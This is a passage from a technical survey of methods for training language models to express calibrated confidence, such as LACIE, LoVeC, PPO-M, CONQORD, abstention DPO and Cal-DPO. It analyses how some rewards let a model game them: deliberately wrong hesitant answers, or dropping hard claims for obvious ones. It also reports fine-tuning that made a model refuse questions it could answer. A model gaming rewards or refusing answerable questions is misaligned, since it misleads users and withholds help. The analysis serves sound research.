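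The biographies test whether calibration extends to claims that the reward did not check. The reward scored each training paragraph on one question, which the request for the paragraph nearly gave away. It did not check other claims, such as whether the Harrow Bridge opened in the 1930s. Band and colleagues requested biographies of 500 people. Claude split each biography into claims, discarded the subjective ones, checked the rest against Wikipedia, and inferred a confidence for each from the text. Calibration did carry over to claims throughout the biographies, though with an ECE of 0.27.

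Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from vaguer claims. Band and colleagues use this to explain why even the supervised stage beat the correctness reward on biographies. In a published example about Rory Byrne, a racing car designer, the comparison model gives five specific years, while the calibrated model gives none. Accuracy here is the share of claims that are true, so a paragraph isn't penalized for leaving details out. The question-answering tests are stricter, since they treat a paragraph that offers no answer as a wrong answer given with full confidence.

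### Real readers and vague wording

Crowdworkers read paragraphs on 1,008 of the TriviaQA questions. Their forecasts had an ECE of 0.12 for the fully trained model, 0.16 after the supervised stage and 0.40 with the correctness reward. These figures are close to those from the simulated reader.

The agreement on individual paragraphs was weaker, with a correlation of 0.63 between the confidence that people and Claude inferred from the fully trained model's text. ECE can hide such differences because it averages over many forecasts. Band and colleagues also selected the crowdworkers with two rounds of tests and then removed five of the 15 finalists for agreeing poorly with Claude's judgments, so the remaining readers were partly chosen for reading like the simulated one. They also had instructions to take the text literally and ignore what they already knew, which ordinary readers won't do.

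The choice of reader matters more when the text uses vague phrases. For the biographies, Claude used a list from a 1990 study of how people interpret such phrases, in which "likely" means 75% and "possible" means 30%. Suppose claims marked "likely" are true 75% of the time, but half of the readers take the word to mean 60% and the other half 90%. The readers' average interpretation is then calibrated, but each reader is off by 15 percentage points. Under the Brier score, this raises the average penalty by 0.15² = 0.0225 compared with writing "75%". A reward computed from many different readers would include this increase, unlike one computed from a single simulated reader.

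The trained model mostly wrote percentages. Two crowdworkers who read the same paragraph agreed more closely after reinforcement learning (correlation 0.89) than after the supervised stage (0.72), although this check used only about 50 questions. The percentages are coarse, with only 50%, 75% and 90% appearing in the three published biographies.

The choice of questions also limits the method. Trivia questions have one short answer that a program can check, whereas a patient reading about a treatment may want to know whether it suits them. Band and colleagues suggest collecting questions that better represent real decisions.

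### Training on whether a listener accepts the answer

Many readers simply accept or reject an answer, often because of its tone, without forming a probability. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) therefore trains a model on a listener's decisions. A speaker, Mistral-7B, writes ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. A listener, also Mistral-7B, reads each response with the answer blanked out, so that it has to judge by the wording, and outputs a probability of accepting it. Probabilities above the median of 0.66 count as acceptance.

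Responses to the same question then fall into three ranks:

1. correct and accepted, or wrong and rejected
2. correct but rejected
3. wrong but accepted

Pairs of responses with different ranks become about 14,000 preference pairs for DPO. (Other methods build DPO pairs from sampled accuracy, without a listener.)

This objective differs from a proper score because it distinguishes only between acceptance and rejection. Suppose a confident and a hesitant response to the same question are each independently correct with probability p. The confident one ranks higher if both are correct (probability p²), and the hesitant one ranks higher if the confident one is wrong (probability 1 − p). Otherwise they tie. The pairs favour confident wording when p² exceeds 1 − p, which happens when p is above about 0.62. They therefore favour it for a model that is right 65% of the time as well as for one that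 is right 99% of the time.

The ranking also places a wrong response above a correct one when the listener rejects both, so a model can get the top rank by giving a deliberately wrong answer in hesitant wording. The models don't seem to have done this on a large scale. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that accuracy on the questions the models answered stayed about the same, perhaps because training lasted at most 250 steps.

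Training with the simulated listener raised the AUROC of Mistral-7B's responses from 0.54 to 0.74, compared with 0.58 for a model trained to prefer correct answers without a listener. ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.12. The model also abstained on 25% of questions, up from 0.8%, although the training data contained no abstentions.

In the human study, five crowdworkers judged answers to 100 trivia questions as if a teammate had given them. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues excluded the cases where the crowdworker already knew the answer.

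| Mistral-7B | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 | 6 | 32 | 10 |
| After training | 30 | 7 | 17 | 24 |

People accepted 76% of the wrong answers before training and 41% after, while accepting nearly as many correct answers as before. This is direct evidence that the training helped people rely on the right answers, although the study is small and some of the rejected responses may have been abstentions. The study doesn't show whether people's confidence matched the accuracy of the answers, since they gave only a yes or no.

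On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the training also raised the share of answers rated truthful from 27% to 55% but lowered the share rated informative from 99% to 90%. Confident answers could become rude, as when the model gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its rationale for being 100% confident that the attack on Pearl Harbor happened in December.

### A confidence for every sentence

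Later work returned to explicit numbers. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, train a model to write a confidence from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A fact-checking model compares the sentence with web pages and gives it a factuality score, also from 0 to 10. With both divided by 10, the reward is based on the average over sentences of

a · log q + (1 − a) · log(1 − q)

where a is the factuality score and can take values between 0 and 1. The best confidence is the expected value of a. A 5 can therefore mean that the model doubts the whole sentence or that it knows half of the sentence to be false, and a reader can't tell which.

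Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on WildHallucinations, a dataset of texts about people, places and other entities that users had asked chatbots about. They first fine-tuned the model for the format, then used either GRPO with this reward or DPO. The two versions in each DPO pair contain the same sentences, but the preferred version has the fact-checked scores and the other has random wrong scores. The table shows how well each method rated the sentences in fixed texts. Rank correlation measures how closely the order of the confidences matches the order of the factuality scores.

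| | WildHallucinations: ECE | Rank correlation | Biographies: ECE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, prompted | 0.060 | 0.09 | 0.241 | 0.01 |
| LUQ | 0.215 | 0.57 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.152 | 0.51 | 0.258 | 0.56 |
| DPO | 0.050 | 0.60 | 0.073 | 0.66 |
| GRPO | 0.025 | 0.57 | 0.042 | 0.65 |

The untrained model's low ECE on WildHallucinations is another case of calibration without information, because its confidences hardly ranked the sentences by accuracy. The trained models ranked sentences only slightly better than LUQ, which measures agreement among several sampled texts. Most of their advantage over LUQ therefore lies in the level of their confidences. A developer could also correct LUQ's level by rescaling its scores on labelled data, but LUQ took about 20 times as long to run as the trained models.

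GRPO's division by the standard deviation made forecasts extreme in other experiments but did no visible harm here. This may be because each response contains many sentences, some true and some false, so no single outcome determines the spread of the rewards in a group.

The model can raise its reward by choosing which claims to make. The published reward code rescales the log score and adds a small bonus for factual sentences. Under this reward, a sentence that is 70% likely to be true earns about 28.6 on average if the model honestly marks it 7. A plainly false sentence marked 0 earns 31.6, and a plainly true one marked 10 earns 33.1. An uncertain sentence earns more than the plainly false one only if it is at least about 95% likely to be true. The reward therefore encourages the model to replace difficult claims with obvious truths, or even obvious falsehoods. Band and colleagues' reward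 avoids this on the question it scores, because that question comes from outside the text.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such exploitation by comparing the length, factuality and variety of the texts before and after training, and by reading 100 responses per method. They found no sign of it. Adding obvious truths would have raised factuality and adding falsehoods would have lowered it, but it stayed stable. This is evidence against a large increase in either one alone, though both could have increased and offset each other.

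## Reward models and preference pairs that favour honest uncertainty

The simulated readers and fact-checkers used in long-form training compare a text with known facts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model only predicts people's preferences, so if it gives higher scores to confident-sounding answers, training will make the language model sound more confident.

### How reward models treat a confidence score

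Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how stated confidence affects reward models' preferences. They used RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is better, and added a random confidence score to each response and a prompt explaining the scale. They then had reward models compare two copies of each response, one with a high score (7 to 10) and one with a low score (0 to 3).

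The reward models that Leng and colleagues tested consistently preferred high confidence scores on both good and bad responses, when they should have preferred low scores on the bad ones. When the worse response in a pair had a high score and the better one had a low score, the models chose the worse response far more often than without scores. Preference datasets rarely contain stated confidence, so these models had probably never learned what a confidence score should mean.

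### Two repairs

The first repair, PPO-M, trains the reward model further on the same responses with confidence attached. Let c be the response that people chose, r the one they rejected, and R the reward model's score. The loss is

−log σ(R(c, high) − R(c, low)) − log σ(R(r, low) − R(r, high))

Both comparisons keep the text fixed and change only the confidence. If people chose the high-confidence response with frequency f, the loss is lowest when high confidence adds log(f/(1 − f)) to the response's score. This increase is 0.85 at f = 0.7 and 2.2 at f = 0.9.

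The reward model is fitted with a log score, which is proper. However, the language model then maximizes the fitted reward, and high confidence earns more whenever f exceeds one half. The high confidence scores are drawn at random from 7 to 10, so the loss does not train the reward model to reward a 7 differently from a 10. The chosen answer may also be incorrect, because people may choose the better of two wrong answers.

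The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence from the response, gets a score r̂ for the remaining text, and compares r̂ with a running average Δ of past scores. With the confidence s rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the reward is

r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

This is linear in s, so the best confidence is 1 for a response whose expected score is above average and 0 for one below average. PPO-C is therefore not a proper scoring rule either.

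The formula also simplifies to 2s·r̂ + (1 − 2s)Δ, so at zero confidence every response earns Δ, regardless of its quality. If the factor of 2 were any larger, worse responses would earn more than better ones at zero confidence.

The running average has another weakness. A reward model learns only from differences between responses to the same prompt, so its scores may not be comparable across prompts. A response may score above Δ because responses to its prompt tend to score high.

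### What the repairs changed

Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B on about 20,000 prompts. A quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked for a confidence score. The table shows results for Llama3-8B when it answers without reasoning first. The first three columns are averages over six datasets covering maths, science, common sense, counting, misconceptions and professional knowledge. MT-Bench and Arena-Hard measure the quality of chat responses.

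| Llama3-8B | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.55 | 51.5% | 7.34 | 10.0 |
| PPO, no confidence in prompts | 0.41 | 0.55 | 54.1% | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| PPO, confidence in prompts | 0.46 | 0.51 | 53.8% | 7.81 | 13.4 |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 0.56 | 54.4% | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 0.54 | 53.6% | 7.87 | 13.7 |

The third row is the best test of the reward model's bias because the bias can act directly on confidence scores there. Calibration worsened, and discrimination fell almost to chance. Ordinary PPO, which used prompts without requests for confidence, slightly lowered this model's average ECE, although Leng and colleagues describe it as harmful to calibration. The rise in accuracy could explain the lower ECE.

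PPO-M and PPO-C both lowered ECE with little or no loss in chat quality. On Mistral-7B, average ECE fell from 0.40 with ordinary PPO to 0.33 with PPO-M and 0.35 with PPO-C. But AUROC stayed near 0.55, so most of the improvement came from lower stated confidence overall. After PPO-C, Llama3-8B got 10% of the maths problems right with an ECE of 0.80, and 91% of the science questions right with an ECE of 0.03, so its stated confidence must have averaged roughly 90% on both.

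Leng and colleagues also added the two confidence comparisons to the DPO loss, a method they call CDPO. They applied it to a version of Mistral-7B already trained with DPO. For comparison, they trained the same model further with ordinary DPO on the same responses without confidence scores.

| Mistral-7B, reasoning first | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DPO model | 0.33 | 0.56 | 63.9% |
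| More ordinary DPO | 0.24 | 0.61 | 65.8% |
| CDPO | 0.18 | 0.66 | 65.3% |

CDPO improved discrimination as well as calibration, and the model's Arena-Hard score rose from 13.4 to 15.9. However, more than half of the ECE gain and about half of the AUROC gain came from the extra data alone.

### CONQORD's reward for agreement

In *When to Trust LLMs*, Tao, Yao and colleagues (2024) first tried a method close to PPO-M. They trained a reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones, then used it to train Llama-2-7B. ECE fell, but so did accuracy. They explain that the model could earn reward by giving a poor response with low confidence.

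PPO-M's loss also never compares a good response with a bad one. But Leng and colleagues started from a reward model that was already trained, and its ranking of plain responses hardly changed during the extra training. That probably explains why PPO-M kept its accuracy.

Tao and colleagues then separated quality from confidence. In their method, CONQORD, a reward model gives each response a quality score R, and the total reward for response i is

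Rᵢ + α Σⱼ (cᵢ − cⱼ)(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)

where c is stated confidence, the sum covers the other responses in the batch, and α is 0.4. A pair of responses adds to the reward when the better one also carries the higher confidence.

For a batch of n responses with average quality R̄, raising the confidence cᵢ changes the reward at the rate αn(Rᵢ − R̄). The best confidence is again 1 for responses above the average and 0 for those below it. CONQORD is thus PPO-C with a batch average instead of a running one, and it isn't a proper scoring rule.

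The reward changes with Rᵢ at the rate 1 + αn(cᵢ − c̄), where c̄ is the batch's average confidence. With n = 32, as in the paper's runs, this rate is negative when a response's confidence is more than 0.08 below average, so the model would get a higher reward for a worse response. If the code sums over the batch as the printed formula does, the separate quality term doesn't remove the original problem.

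| TruthfulQA, before → after | ECE | Correlation of confidence with correctness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.63 → 0.19 | 0.02 → 0.11 | 23.9% → 23.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.21 → 0.15 | 0.35 → 0.40 | 42.1% → 37.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.34 → 0.02 | 0.01 → 0.15 | 32.4% → 32.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.59 → 0.49 | 0.06 → 0.10 | 30.5% → 30.1% |

Accuracy held up in three of the four models, and in all four on Natural Questions. Mistral had a low ECE of 0.02, but its confidence had a correlation of only 0.15 with correctness and so explained about 2% of the variance. Its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy, but its confidence in each answer did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Even so, running a search only when confidence was low improved accuracy on both datasets.

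All three methods need only preference data, not reference answers, so they can be used for open-ended requests. But they tie confidence to predicted approval. A squared penalty on the distance between confidence and a rescaled quality score would give the model an incentive to state intermediate values, but those values would still be forecasts of approval.

### From ten samples to a preference pair

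DPO can also teach a model when to abstain, if the preference pairs reflect what the model knows. The trainer samples several answers to a question and measures either their accuracy or how often they agree. If the result reaches a cut-off, the trainer marks an answer as preferred and "I don't know" as rejected. Below the cut-off, the trainer reverses the two labels. LACIE's pairs depend instead on whether a listener accepts the answer.

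Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" Here are the pairs that two possible sets of ten samples would produce.

| Ten samples | Measure | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | Accuracy, 0.6 | "Canberra" over "I don't know" | "I don't know" over "Sydney" |
| 2 Canberra, 8 Sydney | Accuracy, 0.2 | "I don't know" over "Sydney" | "I don't know" over "Sydney" |
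| 2 Canberra, 8 Sydney | Agreement, 0.8 | "Sydney" over "I don't know" | "Sydney" over "I don't know" |

The pair records only whether the question's share of correct samples was above or below the cut-off. At a cut-off of 0.5, six correct samples and ten correct samples give the same pair.

### Teaching a chat model to decline

In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied the accuracy version to Llama-2-7B-chat and TriviaQA. They sampled ten answers to each of 87,622 questions and, in their main experiment, counted a question as known only if all ten were correct. They fine-tuned the model on half of the questions, using a fixed refusal sentence as the answer to each unknown one. They then built the DPO pairs from the fine-tuned model's sampled responses to the other half.

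Their main measure, the truthful rate, is the share of test questions that the model either answers correctly or refuses when they count as unknown.

| Llama-2-7B-chat on TriviaQA | Correct answers | Refused, counted as unknown | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking it to admit ignorance | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |
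| Best of ten responses, by a reward model | 38.4% | 40.6% | 79.0% |

Fine-tuning alone made the model too cautious. The model knew the answers to 45% of the test questions, but it refused to answer about two-fifths of those, or 19% of the whole test set. DPO restored most of the lost answers, presumably because it also trains the model that a refusal can be the worse response. Choosing the best of ten responses did slightly better, but it required generating ten responses for every question. On Natural Questions, where the model knew far fewer answers, the DPO model's greater tendency to answer became a drawback, and its truthful rate was 66.5%, compared with 69.9% for fine-tuning alone.

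The truthful rate gives refusals too much credit. A question that the model gets right nine times out of ten counts as unknown here, so refusing it counts as a full success. A model that refused every question would score 55%. Cheng and colleagues report that stricter cut-offs make models more truthful, but a stricter cut-off puts more questions in the unknown group, so part of that increase comes from how the rate is calculated.

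DPO can widen the gap in probability between two responses while making both less likely. After plain DPO, the model sometimes failed to reproduce the refusal sentence exactly, and the truthful rate was only 66.1%. Adding a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses raised the truthful rate to 77.9%. Some of that difference may come from how refusals are measured, because the evaluator finds them by matching text and can miss reworded ones.

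*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem with refusals of unsafe requests. Training the model to prefer human-written refusals, to which it assigned low probability, inflated its refusal rate and made it lose other skills. Refusals that the model had generated under a special prompt didn't have these effects. If the same holds for admissions of ignorance, developers should use "I don't know" responses generated by the model as the preferred examples.

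DPO pairs can also discourage honest uncertainty. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), DPO made Qwen3-4B less well calibrated, while fine-tuning on the same data kept it calibrated. For maths and trivia questions, the rejected response was always an empty string. Such pairs favour an answer over a blank, however unsure the model is.

### Doubt about the claims in a longer text

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used agreement among samples to improve biographies and answers to medical questions. Six or ten texts were sampled per prompt. GPT-3.5 split each text into claims and turned every claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" A language model then answered each question 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of those answers that matched the most common one. In each pair of texts, the one with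 the higher average score was the preferred response.

They compared these pairs with others that ranked the texts by how many of their claims Wikipedia supported. The table shows the number of correct and wrong claims per text.

| | Biographies: correct | Wrong | Medical answers: correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B, fine-tuned only | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| DPO on agreement | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |
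| DPO on Wikipedia support | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| DPO on agreement | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| DPO on Wikipedia support | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |

On biographies, scoring claims by agreement removed about as many errors as scoring them against Wikipedia, without using an outside source of facts. It also removed some correct claims. Averaging the claim scores encourages this, because scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.7, and leaving out the last claim raises the average to 0.9 even if that claim is true.

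Preference pairs based on checked facts also favour shorter text. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) built 3,700 pairs from ten sampled responses per prompt, scored by an automatic fact-checker. The preferred responses tended to be shorter because they lacked the false statements. The model trained on these pairs with DPO learned the length difference and gave much shorter answers.

DPO also reinforces the errors in a preferred text, because it trains on the text as a whole. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels each sentence for factual accuracy and trains only on the correct sentences in the preferred text and the incorrect ones in the rejected text.

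These methods for longer text all train the model to leave out claims it has low confidence in, rather than to include them and express doubt. Readers therefore see fewer errors but get no sign of which remaining claims are doubtful.

### The cut-off is a confidence threshold

Choosing a cut-off amounts to choosing a penalty for wrong answers. Suppose answering is the preferred response for a share f of the questions that look alike to the model. If answering counts as a single option, DPO's average loss is lowest when training multiplies the odds of answering by

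(f / (1 − f))^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used, f = 0.6 multiplies the odds of answering rather than abstaining by 58, and f = 0.4 divides them by 58. A model that starts undecided therefore switches from abstaining to answering as f rises past 0.5.

With ten samples, f is the probability that enough of them are correct.

| Correct samples needed | f at p = 0.5 | f at p = 0.7 | f at p = 0.9 | p at which f = 0.5 | Equivalent penalty λ |
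|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| At least 5 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| At least 8 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 2.9 |
| All 10 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 14 |

Requiring ten correct samples is thus like deducting 14 points for an error. The threshold also depends on the number of samples. If the trainer required 20 correct samples out of 20, the switch would come at 0.97 instead of 0.93, although the nominal cut-off would still be 100%.

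Cheng and colleagues also made the threshold adjustable. They combined the datasets from ten thresholds, added one in which every answer was a refusal, and stated a corresponding confidence level in each prompt. Supervised fine-tuning on this mixture gave a higher truthful rate at every threshold than fine-tuning separate models.

The best cut-off depends on the task and the model. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) used agreement among seven samples to select DPO pairs, with no option to abstain. Accuracy was highest at a cut-off of 0.5. At 0.8 too few examples remained, and at 0.3 too many labels were wrong.

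In *RA-DPO* (2026), models that detect sexist text abstain below a threshold. The threshold was chosen on a random half of the test items and checked on the other half. Over 200 random splits, the best threshold for GPT-4o averaged 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The standard deviations for two 3-billion-parameter models were 0.13 and 0.10. Accuracy was still maintained on the unseen half, but a threshold tuned on one small model is a poor guide to the best threshold for another.

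### Consistent errors look like knowledge

Agreement measures whether a model gives the same answer repeatedly. In the Australian example, eight samples of "Sydney" make the wrong answer the preferred response, and DPO then makes it more likely. A stricter cut-off helps only if the model's wrong answers vary more than its right ones. That is a reasonable assumption for an obscure date of birth, where the model could guess many different dates, but a poor one for a common misconception.

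The medical results of Tian and colleagues fit this concern. With agreement-based pairs, Llama-1's wrong claims rose from 6.3 to 6.9 per answer, although the answers also became longer, so the share of correct claims still rose by about one percentage point. Pairs based on Wikipedia lowered wrong claims to 4.5 per answer. For Llama-2, agreement-based pairs reduced errors by a little over half as much as Wikipedia-based pairs did.

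When reference answers exist, as they do for trivia, accuracy labels avoid the problem, but they depend on the checker. Cheng and colleagues accepted any response that contained the reference answer, a test that agrees with human judges about 90% of the time on TriviaQA and a little over 80% on Natural Questions. If a question counts as known only when all ten sampled answers are correct, one mistaken rejection is enough to label it unknown.

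### Pairs that outlive the model

DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, so the labels describe the model that produced the samples. If further training raises p on a question from 0.6 to 0.95, a pair made with a cut-off of 0.8 still teaches the model to decline that question. Online abstention rewards adapt more easily because they grade new samples throughout training. Fixed labels can still do harm in online training, as they did when Wei and colleagues added them to TruthRL's ternary reward.

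Developers have practical reasons to reuse old data. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a workflow in which they train newer models on data generated by older ones.

To test the effect of using labels from a different model, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat, without DPO, on labels showing which questions two other models could answer correctly.

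| Source of the labels | Correct | Refused, known | Wrong | Truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat itself | 28.6% | 19.2% | 6.0% | 74.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.4% | 27.7% | 3.3% | 69.0% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 8.9% | 36.4% | 1.7% | 61.9% |

The other two models could answer fewer of the questions, so their labels contained more refusals. The extra refusals alone would make the trained model more cautious, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the models being able to answer different questions. Labels from a weaker predecessor would have both problems.

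Old samples aren't always harmful. Tian and colleagues took all their agreement scores from Llama-1, yet preference pairs based on those scores cut Llama-2's errors from 5.2 to 2.1 per biography. The pairs rank claims by how likely they are to be true, and that likelihood changes less between models than the set of questions each model can answer.

Some reasons to abstain don't depend on what the model knows. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) builds preference pairs in which the preferred response honestly abstains when the tool a task requires is missing, and uses the tool correctly when it is available. Those labels stay valid for a more capable successor because it would still need the tool.

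## Three meanings of calibration in preference optimization

Several methods for training on preference pairs have "calibration" in their names but don't deal with a model's confidence. Papers in this area use the word for three different properties:

- Calibrated confidence, the meaning used so far: the model's confidence matches how often it is right.
- Ranked likelihoods: the model gives a higher probability to the responses that people prefer.
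- A matched reward scale: the reward implied by the model's probabilities has the same values as the true reward, not just the same order.

A model can have any of these properties without the others, but they are easy to confuse because they share a name. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (2023) lists two methods for ranking likelihoods among its calibration methods.

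### Likelihoods in the right order

The likelihood of a response is the probability the model gives to its whole text. *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) calls likelihoods calibrated if better texts have higher ones. Training data for summarization usually contains one reference summary per document, so a model never learns which of two other summaries is better. The paper's method, SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), samples several summaries from the model and trains it to give more probability to those that resemble the reference.

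Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced resemblance with human preference. For a chosen response c and a rejected response r, the loss is

max(0, δ − log π(c) + log π(r)) − μ log π(y)

The last term, weighted by μ, is ordinary fine-tuning on a target text y and keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. The first term is a margin loss. With δ = 1, as in the paper's experiments, this loss reaches zero once the chosen response is at least e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. If it is only twice as likely, the loss is 1 − log 2 ≈ 0.31. The target is 2.7 whether 55% or 99% of annotators preferred the chosen response, so the likelihood ratio doesn't estimate a probability.

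"SLiC-HF: Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback" trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, using 64,000 human comparisons of summaries by other models. The direct version used these comparisons as training pairs. In the sampled version, the model wrote eight summaries per post, and a ranking model trained on the comparisons picked the better ones. The ranking model rated the trained model's summaries above the human-written references 83% of the time for the direct version and 86% for the sampled version, up from 45% before this training. This test favors the sampled version because the same ranking model labeled its training data.

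Human raters provide better evidence. They preferred the sampled version of SLiC-HF to a 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO in 66% of comparisons, although the two did about equally well when the summaries had similar lengths. The direct version was less stable, and its summaries kept getting longer during training. These results support SLiC-HF as an alternative to reinforcement learning that needs less compute, but they concern summary quality, not the model's confidence.

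### The reward hidden in DPO

DPO compares each response's likelihood with its likelihood before training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the loss from the usual objective of RLHF, which is the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model π₀. For a given prompt, the policy that maximizes this objective is

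π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where R(y) is the reward for response y, and Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

R(y) = β log π*(y)/π₀(y) + β log Z

Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it sums over every possible text. But the probability that a person prefers c to r is σ(R(c) − R(r)), and β log Z cancels because it is the same for both responses. Replacing π* with the model being trained, π, and taking the negative logarithm of this probability gives the DPO loss. The remaining term, β log π(y)/π₀(y), is the implicit reward.

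Let u be log(π(c)/π₀(c)) for the chosen response c, and let v be log(π(r)/π₀(r)) for the rejected response r. The DPO loss is −log σ(β(u − v)), which depends only on the difference between u and v. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.31 if u = 5 and v = −5, and also if u = −20 and v = −30. Training made the chosen response 148 times as likely as before in the first case, and about 485 million times less likely in the second.

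Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. The reward's level therefore doesn't matter if the model fits the rewards of all responses. But a preference pair covers only two responses, and when both become less likely, the lost probability goes to texts that the annotators never compared.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls a fall in the chosen response's likelihood "likelihood displacement". In its simplest experiments, models trained on a single prompt with one-word responses. When the chosen and rejected words were similar in meaning, the words that gained the most probability often meant the opposite of the chosen one. The paper adds that displacement isn't always harmful. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses also fell on test data.

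### How Cal-DPO fixes the level

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, add two squared terms to the preference loss:

−log σ(u − v) + (u − 1/(2β))² + (v + 1/(2β))²

They assign a true reward of ½ to every chosen response and −½ to every rejected one, then divide by β to get the targets for u and v. With β = 0.1, the targets are 5 and −5. The two squares add up to

½(u − v − 1/β)² + ½(u + v)²

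so the first half sets the gap and the second half sets the level, which DPO leaves free. For u = −20 and v = −30, the penalty is 1,250.

The squared terms also dominate the training signal. At the start, when u and v are both 0 and β is 0.1, the upward gradient on u is 0.5 from the preference term and 10 from the squared term. Cal-DPO is therefore close to a regression on fixed labels. The label for every pair is a true reward gap of 1, equivalent to 73% agreement, regardless of how many people agreed.

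The targets aren't always reachable either. A response can become 148 times as likely only if its probability starts below 0.7%. Long responses nearly always do, but a one-word answer may not.

Xiao and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on a general preference dataset. DPO's implicit reward for chosen responses fell below zero during training, while Cal-DPO's stayed positive. The table shows scores on instruction following (IFEval), maths and school science (ARC).

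| Zephyr-7B | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.2 | 28.1 | 2.0 | 58.3 |
| DPO | 10.5 | 21.8 | 1.4 | 61.3 |
| SLiC | 12.5 | 33.7 | 1.4 | 55.4 |
| Cal-DPO | 21.7 | 34.9 | 2.4 | 63.2 |

Cal-DPO had the highest score in all four columns and avoided DPO's drop in performance on maths problems. But SLiC came close on GSM8K without a matched reward scale, so matching the scale isn't the only way to avoid that drop. Xiao and colleagues state that they calibrate rewards, not confidence, and their comparisons use benchmark scores and win rates rather than calibration error.

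### Two pairs that separate the meanings

Suppose a user asks when a small-town library opened. Two responses each give a year and say "I'm 95% sure", but one adds a short explanation and the other rambles. Annotators can't check the year, so they choose the clearer response. The model is right on 60% of such questions. After training, it ranks the two responses correctly, and its implicit rewards exactly match the true rewards.

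In a second pair, both responses say "I'm 60% sure", and training has lowered both likelihoods so far that the model almost never writes either text. The answers it does write still state 60% confidence and are right 60% of the time.

| Chosen, rejected | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihoods before training | −25, −22 | −25, −22 |
| Log-likelihoods after training | −20, −27 | −45, −52 |
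| Implicit rewards (β = 0.1) | 0.5, −0.5 | −2.0, −3.0 |
| True rewards | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| SLiC-HF margin loss | 0 | 0 |
| DPO loss | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Cal-DPO's squared terms | 0 | 1,250 |
| Stated confidence | 95% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Calibration error | 0.35 | 0 |

Cal-DPO's squared terms are zero for the overconfident model and very large for the calibrated one. None of the three losses includes the outcome a, so they can't measure a mismatch between confidence and accuracy. They would favour honest confidence only if the annotators preferred responses that express it.

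### Does either property help confidence?

The evidence is limited, and the most direct test comes from *BRIO* (2022), which trained summarization models with a ranking loss similar to SLiC's. On CNN/DailyMail news articles, the rank correlation between a summary's likelihood and its quality rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of the token probabilities fell from 0.41 to 0.27. On XSum, another news dataset, ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.14.

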